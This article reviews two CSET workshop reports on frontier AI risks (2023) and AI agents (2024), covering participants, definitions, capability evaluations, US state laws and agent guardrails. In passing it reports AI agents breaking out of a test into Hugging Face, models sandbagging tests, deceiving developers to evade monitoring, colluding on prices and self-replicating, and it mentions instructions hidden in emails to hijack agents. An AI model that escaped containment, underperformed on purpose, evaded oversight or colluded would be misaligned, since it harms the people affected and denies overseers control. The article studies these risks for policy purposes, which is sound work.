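# Two CSET workshop reports: risks from frontier AI (2023) and preparing for AI agents (2024)

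## Who met, and what they meant by frontier AI and AI agents

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. It studies how new technologies, chiefly AI, affect national and international security, and it writes mainly for people in government. In October 2023 and October 2024 it published two reports on where AI was heading and what governments and AI companies should do about it. Each report came out of a workshop with invited experts. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji et al., 2023) covers the risks of "frontier AI", roughly the most advanced general-purpose models of the day. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by planning and acting themselves. Neither term has a precise definition, and some of the reports' advice depends on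 which systems each term is taken to include.

### The two meetings

CSET says it was founded in early 2019 and names Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as its main funder. By 2023 it had 63 full-time staff. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $100 million by then, according to the donor list in its annual report (CSET, 2023). The list includes no AI companies, but it does include the Musk Foundation, in the $1 million to $6 million band. Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023.

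The first meeting took place online on 12 July 2023, with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as co-host. It was one of nine roundtables in 2023 that the company designed with civil society organisations, according to *The Changing Landscape of AI*, Google DeepMind's review of the series. The roundtables covered subjects from education to national security, and each produced a written report. Google DeepMind, which had a large stake in AI regulation, was open about its role in convening the discussions and its hope that the results would help policymakers shape the rules.

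CSET hosted the second meeting, a workshop in May 2024, with participants from industry, academia, government and civil society. They spent much of the day in discussion and also tried out an agent by asking it to reserve a library book.

The table lists the people named in the two reports and the accompanying material, with their affiliations at the time. An asterisk marks the five organisers of the 2024 workshop.

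| Affiliation | Roundtable, July 2023 | Workshop, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Helen Toner, John Bansemer, Jessica Ji | Helen Toner\*, John Bansemer\*, Kyle Crichton\*, Matt Burtell\*, Thomas Woodside\*, Andrew J. Lohn |
| AI developers | Lucy Lim, Matt Botvinick, Mikel Rodriguez (Google DeepMind); Ram Shankar Siva Kumar (Microsoft Security Research; also UC Berkeley) | Iason Gabriel (Google DeepMind) |
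| Model testing | Chris Painter (ARC Evals) | Chris Painter (METR) |
| US government and national laboratories | Court Corley (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory) | Samrat Chatterjee (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory); Kathleen Fisher (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency) |
| Other policy institutes | Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI; Centre for the Governance of AI) |
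| Universities | | Anat Lior (Drexel, law); Ketan Ramakrishnan (Yale, law); Rebecca Crootof (Richmond, law); Noam Kolt (Hebrew University, law and computer science); Beba Cibralic (Cambridge) |
| Researchers listed without an institution | | Ashwin Acharya, Krystal Jackson |
| Thanked for the discussion, no affiliation listed | | Alan Chan, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, David Bau, Miranda Bogen |

Toner, Bansemer and Painter took part in both workshops. Painter had the same employer each time, ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and changed its name to METR between the two meetings. The list of ten participants for 2023 comes from *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an article by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), and the same ten people wrote the workshop report. The 2024 report has eighteen authors and lists four other participants in its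 acknowledgements, though more people may have attended.

The mix of participants changed a good deal in ten months. Four of the ten people at the 2023 roundtable worked for AI developers, compared with one of the eighteen authors in 2024. The newcomers included four law professors, which partly explains why so much of the second report is about liability.

When the first report appeared in October 2023, Toner was also on OpenAI's board of directors. OpenAI (2021) had announced her appointment on 8 September 2021. The seat was unpaid, according to an author's note in a blog post by Toner and Fist on a separate set of workshops from the same summer. She left in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When Altman returned, he and Bret Taylor, the new chair, sent staff a message listing a board without her. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated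 as OpenAI’s CEO*, dates that announcement to 29 November.

So a director of OpenAI helped write advice on how governments should oversee OpenAI and its competitors, at a meeting that one of those competitors co-hosted. It is hard to tell whether this influenced the text. Hetzner (2024), in *Fortune*, calls Toner one of the ringleaders of Altman's removal, so she was certainly not loyal to OpenAI's management. She had left the board about half a year before the May 2024 workshop. CSET has since announced that she would lead it as interim executive director from September 2025.

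### How much an expert meeting can show

Each report synthesises a discussion among people the organisers invited. Its authors drew out the themes they thought most important. Neither workshop included a vote, a survey or a numerical forecast.

In the executive summary of its 2023 report, CSET describes a "broad consensus" that language models were only one step towards more capable systems within a few years. It attributes the view that industry carried too much of the responsibility for managing risk to "several participants", which in a meeting of ten could mean three people or seven. For a separate study, CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about what limits progress in the field. A survey can mislead too, but readers can see how many people gave each answer and debate whether the sample was fair.

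The themes in the 2023 report do not necessarily reflect the organisational views of the workshop's hosts, CSET and Google DeepMind. CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”*, a two-page digest for policymakers, extends this disclaimer to the recommendations. The 2024 report focuses on possible harms because its authors expected market forces to take care of the benefits, and it asks readers not to take the resulting list of risks as the participants' verdict on whether agents will do more good than harm. It also leaves some disagreements unresolved. It notes, for instance, that one of its authors has argued that the law of principals and agents suits AI, while another has expressed reservations.

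Google DeepMind's review of its roundtable series describes several limits of the format in a chapter called *Lessons and limitations*. The pre-reading sent to participants influenced how they framed the conversation, which suggests that whoever compiles the reading list also influences the conclusions. Participants found future scenarios hard to discuss. They sometimes agreed more easily about existing problems than about what to do in possible futures, and in other sessions they talked about future forms of governance without connecting them to the present. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) crowded out discussion of other kinds because it was what everyone had in mind in 2023. Each roundtable also had a different host, which made them harder to compare.

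These remarks are about the whole series, not the CSET roundtable in particular. But that meeting was more exposed than most to the problem with future scenarios, because its purpose was to anticipate the future. The report's title borrows from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who spoke of skating to where the puck is going to be.

The reports still have some value as evidence because some participants built advanced models, or tested them for dangerous abilities, when outsiders could see little of either activity. Their agreement that a problem deserved attention is informative, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely the problem was or how soon it would arrive. Later events are a better check on both.

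### Frontier AI

At the 2023 roundtable, "frontier AI" meant general-purpose AI models at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge. People can adapt a general-purpose model to many uses, whereas most AI systems do a single job. CSET's annual report defines frontier AI more briefly as "the most advanced and capable AI systems". Neither definition specifies how far a model can fall behind the leading ones before it stops counting as frontier AI.

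People were using the term in two ways that year, as Toner and Fist explain in their post. (Timothy Fist worked at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.) Some used it for the most capable models at any given time, so which models count changes as the field advances. This definition can be "thin", covering only models of unprecedented ability or scale, or "thicker", including some that are slightly behind. Others used it for any model above a certain level of risk. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the term in this second way, defining frontier models as highly capable ones that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety and global security, such as designing new biochemical weapons or evading human control. Their co-authors included Whittlestone, from the 2023 roundtable, and O'Keefe, from the 2024 workshop.

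As a model ages, it can stop being frontier AI under one definition but not the other. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when the roundtable met, but by late 2026 newer models had far surpassed it, so it is no longer at the frontier under the moving definition. Under the risk definition, a model that was dangerous enough to qualify in 2023 would still qualify, even after newer models surpassed it.

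Toner and Fist prefer the moving definition for regulation because nobody knows exactly what the next and most advanced models will be able to do, so governments should first be able to see how those models are progressing. This definition excludes some risky systems. An older model may still be dangerous, and so might a future version of a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They accept that governments will probably have to manage all of these systems, perhaps under separate rules.

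A legal definition also needs something to measure, and the obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model. It is fairly easy to verify, and for a given type of model it tracks ability well. But a fixed threshold encourages people to avoid it. Toner and Fist compare it to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large transactions into smaller ones. New methods might also achieve the same result with less compute. The question remained open after the roundtable. Three US states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable models, but Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, still finds it hard to draw the line without catching harmless models or missing dangerous ones.

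### From language models to agents

Most of the systems the 2023 participants had in mind were large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text, and it then produces text or computer code in response to what a user types. On its own, an LLM can only produce these responses. The participants expected developers to extend LLMs in five ways. One was to let them use tools, which is the step that leads to agents.

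Software that developers call scaffolding connects the model to its tools. It usually works as a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt containing the goal and instructions for using tools such as a web browser. The model replies in text with what to do next. The scaffolding turns that text into a real command, runs it, and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes another step. The loop continues until the agent reaches its goal or gets stuck. In 2023, small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI built agents this way. A user could ask one to write a pitch for a start-up company and send it to five investors, and it would try, but it would get stuck more often than it finished. In 2024, Toner and colleagues concluded from these unreliable programs that the gap between producing text and taking action might be much smaller than people had assumed.

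Developers did not design LLMs to act, but the 2024 report suggests that they chose to build agents on them because LLMs already had useful abilities to some degree. The models held broad information about the world, could follow instructions in ordinary language, and could plan for open-ended goals. They could also work with the tools people use on a computer, such as email and web pages, so developers did not have to build a special interface for every task.

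There is no agreed point at which such a system becomes an agent, and the 2024 report does not set one. Instead, it treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree, based on four characteristics.

| Characteristic | Less agentic | More agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Carries out single, explicitly defined tasks | Pursues complex, longer-term goals, or several different ones |
| Environment complexity | Works only in simple, predictable settings | Works in open-ended settings with many possible states and actions, where it is hard to model what happens next |
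| Independent planning and adaptation | Follows steps that someone has specified in advance | Makes its own plan and changes it as circumstances change |
| Direct action | Gives a person information or advice to act on | Acts in its environment itself, whether virtual or physical |

An AI agent can act directly without controlling a robot. A program that manages a shop's stock, for example, could use the internet alone to hire people through an online platform or have goods delivered to an address.

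The scheme has no numbers or weights, so it works best for comparing systems that do the same kind of job. When the jobs differ, it can fail to show which system is more agentic. For example, a chess engine chooses and makes its own moves but only on a chessboard, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but doesn't act on it. This is probably not a problem, since the scheme was meant to describe in what ways a system is agentic as well as how much.

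Their hacking example illustrates the characteristics. The least agentic system in it is a chatbot that advises a human hacker by suggesting tactics or writing fragments of code. Such chatbots already existed in 2024. They score low on direct action because nothing happens to anyone's computer until the hacker uses the advice.

The next system can win a "Capture the Flag" contest on its own. In these contests, players typically break into deliberately vulnerable computers to find hidden pieces of text. The goal and environment are simpler than in a real operation, and the 2024 report also rates the system lower on direct action because a contest is a constrained setting.

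The most agentic system takes a general instruction from a human operator, then plans and carries out a complete intrusion against a real target. It scores high on all four characteristics. All three systems could in principle use the same LLM, with different scaffolding and access to the outside world.

AI agents have since carried out real intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) treats the incident as a failure of containment. In the 2024 example, a human operator orders the attack, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside a test.

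## What the 2023 report says about anticipating and testing frontier AI

Participants in the 2023 roundtable complained that most debates about AI's future started from the chatbots of the day. *Pathways & Ideas*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's review, quotes their view that these debates gave little sense of which capabilities might bridge the gap between the present and the future. In response, the report lists five ways developers were extending LLMs, based on material that Matt Botvinick of Google DeepMind presented at the meeting. Botvinick was well placed to know what developers were doing, but the list is less impressive as a forecast because they were already working on all five.

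### Five extensions of language models

The extensions were:

- multimodality, the ability to take in or produce images, audio or video as well as text
- tool use, such as browsing the web or running other programs
- deeper reasoning and planning
- larger and more capable memory
- more interaction between AI systems

Some participants thought tool use was the most worrying of these in the near term, because tools make a wide range of actions possible and those actions can have high stakes and unpredictable results. Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks*, another chapter of the review, quotes these reasons from the report.

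Extensions can also make up for each other's weaknesses. An LLM can only work with a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and in 2023 this was often short. The report's example is a mass spear-phishing attack, in which a criminal sends many people fraudulent emails tailored to each of them. A model with a short context window can't hold the plan, the list of targets and all the messages at once, so it may look incapable of such an attack. But with tools and memory, it could save the list in a file and work through it one name at a time, writing each email, calling a program to send it and recording the result. Anyone who tests the model without these additions will underestimate what it can do with them.

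By late 2026 the first four extensions were standard in the leading commercial products. Developers were also running teams of agents that divided work among themselves, although a typical chatbot user was less likely to notice this.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI companies had begun to test their most advanced models for abilities that could cause serious harm. The CSET executive summary names six groups:

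- autonomous replication, meaning that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges
- knowledge about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- manipulating, persuading or deceiving people
- advanced cognitive abilities, such as long-term planning and correcting its own errors
- situational awareness, or understanding of its own development, testing and deployment

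Knowledge about weapons is a direct concern, while planning is useful for almost everything and makes a model more dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities. Situational awareness could undermine the tests, since a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

Some of these abilities have since improved a great deal. In self-replication tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also found that models could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when prompted to. At that point, it had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting either.

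In the executive summary, CSET calls such evaluations a productive first step but warns against treating them as a complete way to manage risk. At best they give early warning of some risks, and those warnings could trigger mandatory reports and extra safety measures. One reason for caution is that evaluators usually design a test around a particular risk, so a test of whether a model can write malicious code may reveal nothing about whether it can talk an employee into handing over a password.

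The other reason is that harm depends on the setting. A model might produce instructions for making a chemical weapon, but the instructions may be harmless if the authorities strictly control the necessary ingredients. A model can also look safer than it is, as in the spear-phishing example. Evaluating the model alone isn't enough in either case, because the evaluator also needs to know what the model can connect to, who can use it and what obstacles they face.

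A dangerous capability and the harm it causes may therefore arrive at different times. Google DeepMind's review advises decision-makers to distinguish between the two dates and suggests that policy should depend more on when the harm is likely to come. This is sensible, but an evaluation can only help estimate when the capability will arrive. Governments then have to estimate how long they have to prepare, and they may not use the time well. *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026 testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, traced models' growing ability to find serious software flaws back nearly two years. The Forum thought the latest models should not have surprised anyone, yet they had caught some policymakers off guard.

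### From advice to law

The report sorts possible government actions into three groups: creating visibility and understanding, defining best practices, and giving companies incentives or enforcing rules. CSET's two-page summary condenses the advice into two formal recommendations. One is to spread AI expertise more evenly, especially into government. The other is to use specific policy tools, including reporting requirements, support for outside auditors and crisis plans for AI accidents.

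CSET argued that governments can't oversee frontier AI while nearly everyone who understands it works for AI companies. The summary also calls for bringing AI specialists together with experts on particular threats, so that tests cover the most pressing ones. Britain's testing institute, set up in November 2023, a month after the report came out, is probably the clearest example of what the participants wanted. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published the results of its own roundtable on AI and cyber risk (FAS 2026). Participants found that advanced capabilities were still concentrated in companies, while under-resourced public bodies had to handle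 oversight and crises.

Reporting has progressed further. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.

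The law calls a single incident "catastrophic" only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. These criteria overlap with several of the 2023 report's groups, but the law doesn't list persuasion or long-term planning separately. It also excludes risks from information that people could easily get elsewhere in a similar form, which fits the report's point that a model's output is only part of the danger.

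New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and later signed a second bill that brought the act closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The two laws differ mostly in enforcement, according to the text of the second bill (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

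| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
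| Registration | Not required | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

In 2023, Toner and Fist described the idea of a government registry of large models. They hoped that a small body running a registry could be a "seed crystal" for more regulatory capacity. New York's filing duty is similar, but it registers companies instead of models.

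Both states set a high threshold for incident reports. Three of the four types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If an agent broke into another company's computers, as happened in July 2026, but caused no injuries or enormous damage, the developer would have to report it only if it fit the fourth type. Under these rules, regulators mostly learn about harm after it happens, and early warning depends on the companies' own risk assessments.

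The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers many of the same topics. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

Governments have not settled on best practices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists cases where developers' methods conflict with established risk management, or where people agree on a practice but carry it out badly. The state laws largely avoid the issue by having each company write its own framework. Toner and Fist had warned about developers "grading their own homework", but they thought it was too early to mandate particular tests because nobody had agreed on a set of them. They suggested making companies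 report on the tests they already ran and later turning the good ones into requirements.

Outside audits are one way to check AI companies' own work, but California has been slow to require them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

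A separate California law, SB 813, followed on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. It creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as having relevant expertise. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that the law doesn't require developers to hire one. The criteria for recognising these auditors are due in May 2027. Another law, AB 1405, sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029, but it doesn't require developers to have an audit either.

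This may change. In November 2026 California released recommendations for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, against standards set by the state instead of the companies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Developers would also need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. These measures are the closest yet to the crisis plans that CSET recommended, but for now they are only proposals. SB 53 already requires companies to publish how they respond to critical incidents, but it doesn't require them to warn other developers about a dangerous discovery, which CSET also wanted.

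### Less liability for more disclosure

The report suggests that governments could reduce liability for companies that "disclose responsibly", to encourage them to reveal vulnerabilities and evaluation results. Google DeepMind's review describes this more bluntly as loosening liability in exchange for transparency. This suggestion is harder to assess than the others. It would benefit developers, one of which co-hosted the meeting, though that doesn't make the suggestion wrong.

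There is a reasonable case for protecting companies that report honestly on what they find. If a company finds that its model can help with a cyberattack and writes this down, a victim's lawyers could later use the document to show that the company knew. Its own lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer less thorough testing. Some protection might remove that reason. Toner and Fist mention an American precedent for rewarding good behaviour in this way, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It exposes many online companies to potential liability for copyright infringement but gives them a safe harbour if they act responsibly, for instance by taking down infringing material on request.

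The executive summary does not specify what the protection would cover. Stopping plaintiffs from using a safety report as evidence would be a fairly small concession, whereas limiting damages for the harm itself would be a very large one, because the prospect of paying for harm is part of what makes companies careful.

The suggestion also fits poorly with several participants' view that the status quo may leave too much of the responsibility for managing risk to industry. The report's remedy is stronger government, with enough technical expertise to support independent audits and run evaluations. Courts can hold a developer to account before governments have that expertise. If governments reduce liability first and build up oversight later, companies will have even more freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

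California and New York require disclosure and give no general relief in return. Both laws leave existing duties and legal remedies in place. SB 813 originally came much closer to the roundtable's idea. The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 version as offering a "certification shield", a defence against certain civil claims for developers whose systems an approved private body had certified. Under the version that became law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses puts it, so a company can show the audit to a court but can't use it to end the case.

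Companies have reduced their exposure in other ways. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. The same changes made assessments of models used inside companies confidential.

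The state laws show that governments can obtain a minimum of information without offering anything in return, but not whether companies would share more if doing so were protected. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) found that information about how far AI had automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. A narrow protection for sharing that kind of data might be worth trying, alongside the compulsory rules.

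PNNL's article on the roundtable supports the idea by comparing it to the US government's vulnerabilities equities process, which it wrongly describes as giving companies an incentive to disclose cyber vulnerabilities without liability. Federal agencies use the process to decide what to do about software flaws that the government has found or acquired. They can tell the software's maker, so that it can fix the flaw, or keep it secret for purposes such as spying. The process does not offer companies immunity for reporting flaws. PNNL's description is closer to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats if they followed certain rules.

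The real process raises a different question for AI from the one PNNL had in mind. If a government laboratory discovers how to get dangerous help from a model, should it always tell the developer, or might another agency want to keep the method secret? PNNL's caveat applies in either case. Makers of ordinary software can usually patch a flaw once they know about it, but in 2023 nobody knew how to patch an AI system in a similar way. Disclosure might still lead a developer to restrict access or delay a release.

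### Acting before there is proof

The report acknowledges that its concerns are speculative, since people had seen the relevant capabilities "only ... in primitive forms". It argues for acting anyway because the harm could be severe. If governments wait for definite proof that a model can help cause a catastrophe, they may not get it until a catastrophe happens. Legislation also takes time. California's register of auditors is due to open more than five years after CSET recommended supporting them.

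This argument can justify almost any measure against almost any frightening possibility, but it doesn't show which measure would help, and a bad one does harm of its own. Toner and Fist, who favoured some regulation, noted that experts disagreed about when or even whether these risks would materialise. They worried that powerful companies might shape the rules to suit themselves and that burdensome rules would push developers to find ways around them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an "evidence dilemma", in which premature rules can entrench ineffective policies but delay can leave society exposed to serious risks.

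Reporting rules are a good response to the objection because they are useful even if the fears are exaggerated, and they produce some of the missing evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It counts three states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois. The severity argument supports licences or bans much less strongly, because they require some confidence about what the danger is.

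The participants were right not to wait, at least on cyber risks. Singer and colleagues note that within a year of SB 53's passage, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These events don't establish that the report was equally right about weapons or manipulation. They also exposed a weakness in its emphasis on testing, which Toner herself discussed in *Fortune* in 2026. According to CSET's summary of her article, the attack on Hugging Face showed that oversight must go beyond pre-release tests and cover the models that companies use internally.

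The same dilemma now applies to a newer risk, the automation of AI research. California's November recommendations would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast how far this automation will go.

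## How the 2024 report would measure and contain AI agents

During the May 2024 workshop, participants gave an AI agent the simple task of reserving a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C. The agent got both the book and the branch wrong. It had done better in two earlier tests, succeeding completely in one and mistaking only the branch in the other. Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were not yet very useful and that people were unlikely to adopt them widely without further advances.

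Three attempts are too few to measure how often the agent fails, but they show how an agent's mistake differs from a chatbot's. If a chatbot had recommended the wrong branch, the user could have ignored it, but the agent had already made the reservation there.

### Why long tasks were hard

Toner and colleagues attributed the unreliability to the number of steps in a task, since an agent may fail at any of them. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. At 99% success per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures are an illustration and do not come from the 2024 report, but its notes quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making the same point about accuracy below 99.9%.

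The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error, but neither is quite true. An agent that misunderstands the goal at the start will probably get many later steps wrong too. Agents can also check their work and fix mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, its effective accuracy would be 99.9%, and it could handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Researchers were working on this kind of self-correction in 2024.

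### How far agents have come

METR, the testing organisation whose head of policy attended the workshop, measures progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, largely on software tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

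A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, so people can't leave an agent alone for 27 hours and expect good work. If errors were spread evenly over a task, as in the formula above, the same model would have an 80% chance of completing a task of just under nine hours and a 99% chance of completing one of about 23 minutes.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for one leading model early in the year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. The trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the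 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The workshop was right about where agents would succeed first. Toner and colleagues expected early progress in software engineering, where developers can quickly tell whether an agent has done well and use the results to train it. They also expected early adoption in cybersecurity and customer support. They were much less sure about speed, and left open whether agents would improve rapidly, as software agents then did, or remain mainly "research curiosities" for some years.

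AI agents' progress is less clear on work that is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tests. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to convert scores from a different index into METR horizons, which may account for part of the gap. But even a much smaller gap would make time horizons a poor guide to how much ordinary office work an agent can do.

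### Measuring effects as well as models

Toner and colleagues list seven concerns about agents: accidents, misuse, unclear responsibility for harm, threats to data and privacy, users' loss of skills and growing dependence, collusion between agents, and disruption of jobs. Most of these depend on where people use an agent and what it interacts with. For instance, pricing agents from competing shops might learn to collude to keep prices high even if each had passed its own tests.

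This is why testing a model alone, already a weakness of many dangerous-capability evaluations, is especially inadequate for agents. Tests need to show how an agent behaves when websites, other programs and other agents respond to it, so testers need realistic environments that include these systems. Otherwise, people will discover most of the risks from what agents do in the real world, where mistakes have consequences.

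The 2024 report also proposes collecting data on agents' effects after release. Its authors compare this to environmental monitoring, which can complement a factory's duty to measure the chemicals it releases. They suggest five kinds of data:

- layoffs in sectors that agents might automate
- adoption rates, for example from surveys of consumers and businesses
- agents' share of web traffic
- what people use agents for and how much, in anonymised totals from developers
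- how far AI companies use agents to automate their own research

Some of this would be hard to interpret. A company may lay people off for many reasons, and websites can count agents only if they can distinguish them from people. The last item poses a different problem because AI companies own most of the data.

CSET held a separate workshop on that item in July 2025. By then, companies were using AI heavily in their research but had released only patchy information about it. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's January 2026 report, explains why. Companies had little reason to spend money collecting the data, and much of it was commercially sensitive. They also had some incentive to select information that would attract investors. Among other things, the participants wanted to know the size of the tasks researchers delegated to AI and how far the best internal models were ahead of public ones.

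Better data might not settle the debate over how fast this automation will go. People who expect rapid progress can treat an obstacle as a temporary problem with the software around the model, while those who expect slow progress can reply that companies have automated the easy tasks first. CSET also warned that a strict legal duty to disclose could lead company lawyers to restrict what employees now share informally with the government.

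Anthropic has since given METR, an outside evaluator, access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is much better evidence than CSET had in January. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so the public still depends on what a company agrees to release.

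### Where to put the guardrails

The 2024 report describes three layers where technical guardrails can go. The model layer is the underlying LLM. The system layer adds the scaffolding and other software that determine what the agent can do and record what it does. The ecosystem layer is everything the agent interacts with, such as payment services and social media platforms.

The developer of an agent that must not spend more than $100 could train the model to respect the limit, write software that blocks larger payments, or rely on the user's bank to refuse them. Training is the weakest of these because it had so far only made bad behaviour less likely and could not rule it out. The bank's refusal works regardless of who built the agent. Workshop participants concentrated on the system and ecosystem layers for similar reasons.

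The table groups the main guardrails by their intended purpose. An asterisk marks each drawback or difficulty that Toner and colleagues do not mention.

| Objective | Guardrail | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Identification: agents disclose that they are AI, or carry a unique identifier | Makes users easier to track; it may be unclear what counts as one agent |
| Visibility and control | Real-time monitoring: software watches agents and raises an alarm or intervenes | An AI monitor adds complexity and is itself hard to understand |
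| Visibility | Activity logs: a record of what the agent did | Stored records create privacy and security risks |
| Control | Interruptibility: a user or provider can halt the agent | Stopping abruptly in the middle of an action may cause harm |
| Control | Reversibility: an "undo" function | Many actions are irreversible; asking for approval before those takes time\* |
| Control and security | Access control: agents and users must prove that they have permission | Extra checks and credentials to manage\* |
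| Trustworthiness | Human in the loop: a person can check and change the agent's actions | Makes an agent less useful for independent work |
| Trustworthiness | Explainability: users can see why the agent acted | Researchers can't yet reliably explain how these models work |
| Trustworthiness | Integration testing: trying the agent with its real tools | Realistic test environments are expensive to build\* |
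| Security and privacy | Adversarial testing and training: making the agent resistant to malicious input | May reduce performance |
| Security and privacy | Data minimisation: keeping as little user data as possible | Leaves the agent less information with which to adapt to its user |
| Security and privacy | Encryption and secure hardware | Protected processing may need too much computing power |

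### Activity logs and privacy

The conflict between visibility and privacy is clearest with activity logs. Suppose an agent that manages someone's email and bills pays a fraudulent invoice. An investigator would want to know whether the user approved the payment, the agent misread the invoice, or a criminal hid instructions for the agent in an email. To find out, the investigator would need a log of the user's request, the email and each of the agent's steps, but that log would also reveal the user's correspondence and bank details.

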